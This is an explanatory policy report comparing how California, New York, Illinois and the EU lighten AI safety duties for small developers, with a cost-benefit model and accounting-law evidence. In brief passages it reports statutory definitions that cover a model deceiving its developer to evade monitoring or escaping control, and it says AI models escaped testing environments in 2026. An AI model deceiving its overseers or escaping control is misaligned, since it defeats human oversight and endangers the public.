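# Lighter safety duties for small AI developers, and what exempting small firms has done elsewhere

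## Why a law might ask less of small firms

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to place duties on companies that develop AI models. A developer may have to evaluate its models by testing them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, publish an account of how it manages the risks, and report serious incidents to a public authority. Several of these laws place lighter duties on small developers. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the European Union allows small and mid-sized firms lighter paperwork. Lawmakers usually defend the difference on grounds of cost, since a report that takes up a small part of a large company's legal department can occupy a ten-person firm for weeks.

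Whether a small AI developer should owe the same evaluations and reports as a large one depends on what the evaluations and reports cost and how much harm they prevent. Some of that harm may be external, meaning that it falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. Governments have exempted small firms from audits, labour rules and bank supervision for decades, so there is theory and measurement to draw on, most of it older than any AI law.

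### Ways to lighten a duty

A size-based exemption removes or lightens a duty for firms below a set size. The simplest kind removes the duty entirely. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act applies only to employers with 15 or more employees, one of many such cut-offs in US law that Bradford collected in *Does Size Matter?* (2004). A legislature can also keep the duty but require less of smaller firms, which is called tiering. Bradford imagines a building code that requires accessible elevators, flashing alarm lights and Braille signs in large buildings, only the lights and signs in medium-sized buildings, and only the signs in very small ones.

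A law can give new firms more time to comply. Newly listed US companies below a revenue ceiling have up to five years before an outside auditor must check their accounting procedures, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Or a government can keep the full duty and help firms meet it, as the US workplace-safety and environmental agencies try to do with handbooks for small businesses.

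These methods give up different amounts of protection. A full exemption gives up all the protection the duty would have provided at small firms, while help with compliance gives up none but has taxpayers cover part of the cost. A delay gives up protection in a firm's early years, when its procedures are probably least developed. ITIF's *Reform the Regulatory Flexibility Act to Benefit New Firms* (2018) nonetheless prefers age to size as the test, arguing that general small-business exemptions shelter firms that are usually less productive and pay lower wages. It would concentrate relief on businesses less than two years old and would consider exempting them from most regulations.

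### Ways to measure size

Lawmakers have measured whether a firm is "small" in at least five ways. US wage law uses revenue, exempting businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly sales from certain record-keeping duties. Securities regulators use public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. France uses headcount, and Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* explains that many of its labour rules begin at 50 employees. SB 1047, an AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, used spending, with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Most AI thresholds up to early 2025 used training compute, the number of computing operations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a since-rescinded US executive order set one at 10^26.

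The choice of measure matters because different measures sort firms differently. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by headcount, while a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI looks large. Share value separates firms well when the people at risk are shareholders. In May 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed to exempt many more listed companies from an auditor's check of their controls while keeping their ordinary audits (Cooley, *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). The exempt group would contain 80.8 percent of companies but only 6.5 percent of all public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, according to an SEC estimate in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company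 Filer Status Framework*. The dangers of AI models may not be concentrated in the largest developers in the same way.

Bradford advises measuring a firm's size by whatever quantity the rule's benefit grows with, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or tons discharged for a pollution limit. If that quantity is hard to observe, a proxy such as sales will do, provided it tracks it closely. Bommasani and colleagues reach much the same view about AI. They say a revenue or headcount test suits a law meant to shelter start-ups, and a test of what the model can do suits a law meant to prevent its misuse.

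A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, but it learns the model's test results only after development and the model's effect on the public only after release. By then it is too late to impose duties on how the developer handles its training data.

### Weighing cost against harm

Let *s* be the size of a firm. A duty costs the firm F + v·s a year, where F is the fixed compliance cost, the part that does not shrink with the firm, and v·s is the part that grows with it. Someone has to read the rule, work out whether it applies, design a procedure and train staff, and that work is much the same for five employees as for five hundred. Dividing by size gives the burden per unit of size, F/s + v, which climbs steeply as *s* gets small. US audit fees show the pattern. Among companies that filed reports on their accounting controls for 2004, the median fee was 1.14 percent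 of revenue for those worth less than $75 million and 0.13 percent for those worth over $1 billion, according to RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*

Against the cost stands the expected harm that the duty averts, p·r·L. Here *p* is the chance that the firm fails in a given year in the way the duty is meant to stop, *r* is the share of such failures that the duty prevents, and *L* is the loss when a failure happens. Exempting the firm is efficient, in the economist's sense of leaving society better off on balance, when

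F + v·s > p·r·L.

An invented example shows how much depends on *L*. Let F be $200,000 and *v* be $1,000 per $1 million of revenue. Every firm has a 2 percent chance of failure each year, and the duty prevents half of the failures, so p·r is 1 percent.

| | Firm with $2 million in revenue | Firm with $200 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the duty | $202,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 10.1% | 0.2% |
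| Harm averted if a failure costs one year's revenue | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Harm averted if a failure costs $100 million at any firm | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

In the first case, the loss L is proportional to the firm's revenue s, so L = k·s. The duty then costs ten times what it saves at the small firm and a fifth of what it saves at the large one. An exemption is right for firms with revenue below F/(p·r·k − v), about $22 million here, because the duty costs more than it saves at every firm below that size.

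If a failure instead costs $100 million whichever firm causes it, the small firm should owe the duty. The net gain from regulating it is $798,000, compared with $600,000 for the large firm, because the large firm spends more to buy the same protection. On these figures, the firms that should be exempt are those with more than $800 million in revenue. The burden on the small firm is 10 percent of revenue in both cases, so the burden alone cannot settle whether to exempt it.

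Real cases will often lie in between, with a loss that starts at some minimum, L₀, and rises with the firm's size. The cut-off then drops to (F − p·r·L₀)/(p·r·k − v), and it disappears once p·r·L₀ reaches F. In the example, a minimum loss of $20 million per failure is enough to remove the case for exempting any firm.

Estimates of a rule's costs and benefits are unreliable. Bradford warns that an agency proposing a rule has a motive to understate its cost, and that the firms answering surveys have a motive to overstate it. Benefits are even harder to estimate, and he quotes two economists who call most such estimates "guesstimates".

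### The dispute over small-firm exemptions

Bradford built essentially this model and concluded that, leaving aside the cost of running an exemption, there is always some size below which regulating a firm does more harm than good. He thought this held whatever the exact shape of the curves. Richard Pierce, another law professor, had argued in 1998 that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation targets, and would do so even without exemptions. By Bradford's account of that article, Pierce held that any rule whose benefits exceed its costs is a good rule. Bradford replied that such a rule can still cost more than it is worth when applied to the smallest firms. Even if harm per unit of size is highest in small firms, total harm falls to zero as a firm shrinks to nothing, while the cost of compliance falls only to F, so below some size compliance costs more than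 the harm it could prevent.

That reply works only because he assumes that the benefit starts at zero. The assumption is safe for minimum wages, since an employer with no workers underpays nobody. It fails for a company with almost no revenue whose model could help someone build a weapon. A defender of the theorem could fairly answer that revenue is the wrong *s* for such a company, and that harm does go to zero as the model's dangerous abilities go to zero. But that answer supports an exemption for weak models, which a low-revenue company with a strong model could not use.

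Bradford was also less sympathetic to small business than one might expect from his theorem. Machinery, like compliance, costs less per unit at large scale, and economists do not usually ask the government to protect small firms from that disadvantage. He therefore gives little weight to a small firm's competitive handicap, or even its survival, if regulating the firm averts more harm than it costs. In his example, five small firms would each spend 100 on compliance for a benefit of 90, so regulating them would not be worthwhile if they stayed separate. But if they could merge for 50 and then comply for 350, the same total benefit of 450 would cost 400, and regulating them and letting them merge would be better than exempting them.

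Exemptions also require officials to enforce the threshold and firms to work out whether they are exempt, and some firms will limit their size to stay below it. After accounting for these effects, Bradford judges exemptions case by case.

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) models regulators who tax a harmful activity and pay to administer the tax. In the model, when compliance costs big firms less per unit, lighter rules for small firms can, under certain circumstances, leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Brock and Evans also warned that tiering can keep inefficient small businesses open when their operation lowers social welfare.

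*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) poses the most serious challenge to the simple cut-off. In its model, firms harm outsiders in proportion to their output, so the challenge does not depend on a fixed loss. Regulation reduces the harm per unit but does not eliminate it, and firms that produce no more than a set ceiling are exempt. In the case that interests Kaplow most, the most efficient firms produce above the ceiling and comply, moderately efficient firms produce exactly at the ceiling, and the least efficient would produce less than that anyway. If the government raises the ceiling, some regulated firms cut their output to qualify for the exemption. They then cause more harm per unit but make fewer units, so total harm can rise or fall.

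Firms that do not pay for the harm they cause produce too much, so a compliance cost has a separate benefit when it shrinks their output or drives the weakest of them out of business. Kaplow shows that higher compliance costs need not justify a wider exemption, and that having no exemption can be best however high those costs are.

Kaplow adds that the $2 million firm in the example above could not pay for a $100 million loss, so the threat of a lawsuit would restrain it less than it would a rich company. Economists treat this inability to pay as a standard reason to regulate before harm occurs. Kaplow remarks that the firms this reason applies to most strongly are often exempt in practice.

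Another objection is that size tests may miss part of the cost they are meant to relieve. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025), academics who gave evidence to a US House subcommittee, reported that financial regulation has important indirect costs that can arise whatever the firm's size.

### Two kinds of small AI developer

The phrase "small AI developer" covers two kinds of business for which the formula gives quite different results. One is a start-up that builds a product on another firm's model, such as a tool that drafts letters for dentists. If the original developer has tested that model properly, a second full evaluation by the start-up would prevent few additional failures, so *r* is low and the fixed cost is hard to justify. This changes if the start-up retrains the model in a way that adds abilities or removes safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want separate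 obligations for the initial developer and for a firm that later modifies the model.

The other business is a company that trains a highly capable model of its own but has little revenue, so a revenue threshold puts it in the same class as the dentists' start-up. No upstream developer has tested its model, and the damage from misuse depends on what the model can do and who gets hold of it, not on the company's revenue. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small entities can build influential and potentially risky models, and they caution against the customary measures of company size for that reason.

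### Terms and methods from the accounting evidence

Much of the measured evidence on exempting small firms concerns company accounts. After the accounting failures at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires a management assessment, a yearly report in which a listed company's managers judge its internal controls. These are the company's procedures for keeping its accounts accurate and its assets safe, such as requiring two people to approve any large payment. Section 404(b) adds auditor attestation, an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. Every listed company must produce the management assessment, but many smaller ones are exempt from attestation. They are in roughly the same position as an AI developer that must test its own models but need not let an outsider check the work.

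Managers and auditors both look for material weaknesses, which are flaws in internal controls that leave a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for these audits, a company can have a material weakness even when its accounts contain no serious error. A restatement, by contrast, corrects an error in accounts the company has already published. Researchers count both, but the counts include only problems that somebody has found. A company with poor checks may report few weaknesses because it failed to find them, and it cannot correct an error that nobody has noticed.

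Exempt companies are also smaller and often younger than the rest, so a raw comparison of their restatements with those of large companies mixes the effect of the exemption with the effect of being small. Difference-in-differences compares the change in each group's rate instead, so lasting differences between the groups cancel out. Suppose a new law exempts small companies, and the share of them that restate their accounts each year rises from 8% to 9%. Over the same period, the share among larger companies, for which the law changed nothing, falls from 6% to 5%. If the small companies' rate had also fallen by 1 percentage point, it would have been 7%, so the estimated effect of the exemption is an increase of 2 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the law, so it fails if something else affected one group more at the same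 time.

Sometimes researchers have no such parallel group and must compare companies after a law with similar companies before it. In a study that GAO reviewed, Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon compared 312 companies that filed to go public under lighter rules between 2012 and 2015 with 757 share offerings from 2003 to 2012 by companies that would have qualified for those rules. The earlier period includes the 2008 financial crisis, and matching companies by size cannot remove its effects.

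A threshold comparison looks only at companies close to the line. A company with a public float of $74 million is much like one with $76 million, so if outcomes jump at $75 million, the duty that begins there is the likely cause. This reasoning fails when companies deliberately stay below the line, since a company that stayed small to avoid an audit may have had something to hide from the auditor. The warning sign is bunching, an unusual number of firms just below the threshold. Bunching also helps researchers estimate how costly firms think the duty is, because it shows how much growth they give up to avoid it. Research on French labour rules presented by Microeconomic Insights uses firms' behaviour around the 50-employee line to estimate the cost of regulation in this way. Even without bunching, a threshold comparison measures the effect only near the threshold. The effect may differ for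 a company a tenth the size of those near the line, or for one that has never sold shares to the public.

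## California and New York: duties that depend on a developer's revenue

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first bill on powerful AI models, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. A start-up with no customers would have owed every duty in the bill if it had trained such a model.

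SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, assess it for critical harms before release and hire an outside auditor, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the bill that replaced it. A developer whose model caused deaths, injuries or property damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model at the threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

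Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused only on the most expensive models. He warned in his veto message that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or even more dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, reported that critics also expected the threshold to go out of date, so that it would cover routine development and miss smaller models trained by more efficient methods.

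### From spending to revenue

In early July 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, applied to anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue or spending. An Assembly committee then added a revenue floor of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", in the words of its July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The same amendments would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, which left time for an AI auditing industry to grow.

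By September, legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. They raised the revenue floor to $500 million, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), a US policy group.

The July version applied every duty only to "large developers", so a company with less than $100 million in revenue would have had none. The September version raised that revenue threshold, but partly offset the change by giving all frontier developers a short list of duties regardless of revenue. Frontier developers are those above the compute line. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue therefore has more duties under the final law than it would have had under the July amendments, while one with $300 million has fewer.

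The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, from 2025, also used a spending test, combining the 10^26 threshold with a requirement of more than $100 million in compute costs. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment, replaced that text with California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue test. Some summaries, including the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), still list the $100 million cost condition as part of New York's law, although the amendment removed it.

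Illinois became the third state to adopt this scheme when its governor signed a similar act on July 6, 2026. The act reserves its heavier duties for developers above the same $500 million revenue threshold, and it restores the independent audit that California had dropped. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Smaller frontier developers do not have to be audited in any of the three states.

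### What each class of developer owes

In both California and New York, a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

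The table compares the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with those in New York's amended act.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | Due when a new or substantially modified model is released | Same |
| Incident reports | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred; same 24-hour rule |
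| Truthful statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| No retaliation against whistleblowers | Every frontier developer | Yes, with notice to staff of their rights | Not in the act |
| Published safety framework | Large only | Developer must follow it and review it yearly | Same |
| Summaries of risk assessments, in the transparency report | Large only | Includes results and the role of outside evaluators | Same |
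| Reports on risks from internal use of models | Large only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers | Large only | Yes | Not in the act |
| Ownership disclosure and fees | Large only | None | Filing every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
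| Civil penalties in the act | Large only | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Start date | | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A smaller frontier developer can complete the report without testing its model for dangerous abilities, and neither law requires it to run such tests.

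*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that frontier AI laws tend to share: a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce catastrophic risk. In California and New York, all four apply only to large developers. This exemption goes further than the one in US accounting law, which exempts small listed companies from the auditor attestation but still requires the management assessment.

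Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the duty has less effect if the developer doesn't look for them. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer is likely to notice this kind only if it monitors its models well. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have anything to report. New York's period can start earlier, once the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, but a company with poor monitoring may not learn those facts either.

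Enforcement is also weaker against smaller developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue breaks the law in both states if it conceals a reportable incident, but neither act sets a civil penalty for that developer. Both acts leave other legal remedies in place, and in California an employee who faces retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size. Penalties for large developers are modest. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

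The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company stays in the lighter class until the year after its revenue passes the threshold. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not owe a safety framework until 2028. The test also counts the revenue of affiliates, which are companies linked by control. A laboratory with no revenue is therefore large if a company with $600 million in revenue controls it. If that company holds only a minority stake without control, the laboratory stays in the lighter class, however much the company has invested.

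### Arguments for the revenue test

The Assembly committee defended the two classes on the grounds that developers with more resources would carry the stricter duties, while every frontier developer would meet minimum transparency and reporting requirements. In its findings, the legislature gave a slightly different reason, to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold already does that, because a company behind the frontier has usually not trained a model with 10^26 operations. The revenue test helps smaller companies that have reached the frontier, which the finding does not specifically justify.

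Lawmakers also drew on the California Report, which Newsom commissioned after his veto. Bommasani and colleagues agree that "a single threshold metric is inadequate for governance" because AI systems pose different risks. They want lawmakers to be able to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set. SB 53 follows this advice in part, by using compute to decide which models it covers and revenue to decide how much their developers must do. But the report is weak support for a revenue threshold, because it is cautious about ordinary measures of company size.

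A stronger reason for giving smaller developers lighter duties is that equal duties would give the largest companies an advantage over their challengers. The legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily created and published safety frameworks. A legal duty to have one adds little to their costs, while a new competitor has to write one from scratch.

That finding can also support the opposite conclusion. A rule changes least at companies that already do what it requires, so a duty to publish a framework may prevent more harm at a newcomer that would otherwise have no framework. The incumbency argument is based only on the newcomer's higher fixed cost, but in the earlier cost formula the newcomer also has a higher *r*, the share of failures that the duty prevents.

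A developer with little revenue can still be well funded. SB 1047 paired a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. If a developer spends that much on a model, the hypothetical fixed cost of $200,000 from the earlier example would add 0.2 percent, even if the developer has no revenue. The cost argument for lighter duties will get stronger if computing becomes cheaper and companies with much less money can reach 10^26 operations.

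Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes only a handful of models as above the 10^26 line in mid-2026, so the revenue test can have relieved very few companies so far. More developers are likely to cross that line, as the article cites projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Chilson's objections

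Neil Chilson, a technology-policy commentator, made the most direct criticism of the revenue threshold in *More on SB 53* (2025), written while the bill awaited its final votes. He argued that if the legislature fears what powerful models can do, the developer's revenue is irrelevant, because a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it. He attributed the exemption to coalition-building by Wiener and advised companies to expect it to shrink or disappear.

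The definition of catastrophic risk supports him because its minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is the same for every developer. A duty that costs a low-revenue developer $200,000 a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by 1 in 5,000.

Supporters of the revenue test could reply that revenue roughly tracks use. Criminals have fewer chances to misuse a model with few paying customers, so the probability of harm may rise with revenue even if the size of the harm does not. This is plausible for a model available only through a paid service. The argument fails for a model that the developer gives away for anyone to download, and it has little bearing on a model that causes damage while the developer is using it internally.

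Chilson did not want more duties for small developers. He thought the risks were small, doubted that SB 53's requirements would reduce them much, and judged that the costs exceeded the benefits for companies of every size. He also granted a practical case for sparing newcomers an expensive compliance programme. He identified an inconsistency in the law, which legislators could remove by extending the duties to small developers or by repealing them for large ones, and the choice depends on how much harm the duties prevent.

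His second complaint is that the $500 million threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. He cites a NAICS Association count of about 9,100 US companies with sales above that level in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. If one of them trained its own frontier model, it would be a large frontier developer from the start. Chilson thought this would discourage such companies at the margin, but he expected nearly all of them to license a model anyway. This objection is weaker than the first, because a bank that can pay to train a frontier model can also pay for a safety framework, and its inexperience with AI hardly justifies lighter duties.

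He also said that large buyers might get their models from smaller developers that escape the heavier duties. The rule on affiliates would prevent this only where the buyer controls the developer. He added that companies might limit their growth to stay below the revenue threshold, as some French firms do to stay below 50 employees.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 applies to companies that adapt another developer's model. Chilson read the law as placing no obligations on them. A commenter on his post disagreed, pointing out that the law counts computing from "the original training run" as well as any later fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model. On that reading, a start-up that fine-tunes a frontier model might become a frontier developer itself, and would then have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The definition of a frontier developer favours Chilson's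 reading, because it refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and a start-up has not used the computing that went into someone else's training run.

### Plans to change the threshold

California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may in future "pose significant catastrophic risk", and that further legislation may then be needed. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the state attorney general to report promptly to the legislature, with a proposal, if the attorney general found that less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk.

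The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It can only make recommendations, and the law directs it to keep the "large" class aimed at "well-resourced" developers. The department could therefore recommend replacing revenue with a better measure of resources, such as money raised from investors, but it has little encouragement to recommend abandoning the size test. The Assembly committee did say that the department could propose criteria based on what models can do.

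New York gave its regulator more freedom. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The act does not limit those additional requirements to large developers.

Evidence on how the laws work will arrive slowly. California exempts individual incident reports from its public-records law, and its Office of Emergency Services is to publish yearly summaries, without company names, starting on January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the design decisions California still has to make.

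The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the compute threshold, even though US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American models. A developer below that threshold has no duties under these acts, however large its revenue. The Reason Foundation supports a limited law in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, but says the law's value depends on whether California keeps updating the definition of "frontier".

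Newsom has since proposed much broader duties. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments, he ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on stronger oversight. The recommendations, which appeared in November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), call for baseline standards for "all AI developers", independent testing during training, development and deployment, and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. If the legislature took "all" literally, companies far below both thresholds would owe safety duties for the first time. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

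California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and faster action generally needs a two-thirds vote or another special route (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Newsom has signed two bills on auditing, but neither requires developers of any size to be audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029.

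The federal government could override the states before any of this happens. KPMG (2026) warned in August that some state AI laws may be challenged or displaced by federal law under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's National Policy Framework for AI. The Justice Department has a task force whose targets include California's laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum.

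SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommended definitions with any federal ones, as far as the act's purposes allow, so a federal size test could lead California to change its own. California can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A federal rule that exempted small frontier developers might not qualify, and they would then still have to report to California unless Congress had overridden the state law.

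## The European Union: lighter paperwork for small and mid-sized firms

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a ten-person company that sells a high-risk AI system must meet the same safety requirements as a multinational, but it gets a shorter form to fill in, simpler internal procedures, cheaper assessments and lower maximum fines. The heaviest duties for the largest general-purpose models depend on training compute, whatever the developer's size. The laws of California and New York, by contrast, drop most safety duties for developers below a revenue threshold.

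### High-risk systems

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk according to their use. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants, mark exams or score borrowers, and those that act as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, must assess and reduce its risks, check its training data, allow for human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. The provider must also document this work and run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. Before the system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. Once it is on sale, the provider must report serious incidents.

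Small providers must meet these requirements too, but small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, can comply more easily. They may supply their technical documentation on a simplified form written by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The form still covers every item on the Act's standard list, and the outside organisations that assess some products must accept it. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Act's recent amendments, describes the benefit as "a more proportionate format, not a lower substantive standard".

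Assessors must also charge SMEs lower fees, in proportion to the firm's size. This helps only some SMEs, because most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products. Among these systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor.

SMEs have priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. A sandbox gives a small company advice that a large one would buy from lawyers, and it lets the regulator see the system early. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by August 2, 2027.

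Fines differ more sharply. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a company with €2 million in turnover faces at most €60,000. Read literally, the rule sets the maximum at zero for a company with no turnover in the previous year, although the authorities could still order its product off the market.

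The simplified form and procedures are meant to lower the fixed compliance cost while preventing as many failures as before. The lower fines may lead to more failures, because a small provider has less to lose by ignoring the rules.

### General-purpose models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. All developers of these models must provide some basic documentation, with exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

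A start-up without customers has all of these duties once its model crosses the computing threshold, which is a tenth of California's. The developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the computing used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it. Both exceptions depend mainly on the model's abilities and reach.

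Most developers show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts completed in July 2025. Its safety chapter allows simplified compliance for smaller signatories, such as exemption from some reporting commitments. Under the Act itself, reporting commitments in such codes should reflect differences in size and capacity. Smaller signatories still have to evaluate their models and reduce the risks.

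California does nearly the reverse for low-revenue frontier developers, requiring incident reports but no testing. The EU's approach fits the earlier cost formula better when the possible loss does not depend on revenue, because it keeps testing, the duty most likely to uncover a dangerous ability. But with lighter reporting, the regulator learns less about what the tests found.

The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with no lower maximum for SMEs. A small company that builds a recruitment tool therefore risks a far smaller fine than a company of the same size that trains a general-purpose model.

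### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act. Parliament adopted it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The member states' governments adopted it on June 29 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The final text set its entry into force for the third day after publication (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), which was July 27 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

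The amendments extend several kinds of relief to small mid-caps, the size class just above SMEs. A small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a yearly turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The Council of the EU takes these limits from a Commission recommendation, and each is three times the limit for SMEs.

| Relief for providers of high-risk systems | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
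|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since 2026 |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified compliance with some parts of quality management | Yes, since 2026, if independent; before that, only microenterprises | No |
| Reduced assessment fees | Yes | No |
| Priority in a sandbox run by the EU's AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Lower of the two maximum fines | For all breaches | For all except prohibited practices |

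The law's stated reason for the extension is that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs. The extension is also meant to ease the jump in duties when a company outgrows the SME class. For a company with €150 million in turnover, the new rule on fines cuts the usual maximum from €15 million to €4.5 million. A small mid-cap still faces the higher maximum if it sells a prohibited system, such as an app for making fake nude images of real people.

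According to an article on EUbusiness, the EU has 43,420 companies larger than SMEs, and about 38,000 of them now count as small mid-caps. That leaves only about 5,400 in the top class. These figures cover every industry, and most of the companies do not make AI systems.

The size test also admits companies with a lot of money and little revenue. The recommendation excludes a company on financial grounds only if it exceeds both the turnover limit and the balance-sheet limit. An AI developer with 300 employees, €20 million in turnover and €3 billion in the bank would therefore be a small mid-cap. According to Europalov's *Kommisjonsrekommandasjon (EU) 2025/1099 av 21. mai 2025 om definisjonen av små midcap-bedrifter* (2025), the double test is meant for trading firms, which have high turnover for their size. The recommendation also leaves most venture capital funds out when measuring a company's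 size, so that innovative companies can raise money without losing their status.

A company normally counts as independent only if no other company holds 25 percent or more of it. If one does, some or all of that investor's staff and turnover may count towards the limits, so a large industrial investor can push a small firm over them. California's test is looser on this point because it depends on control.

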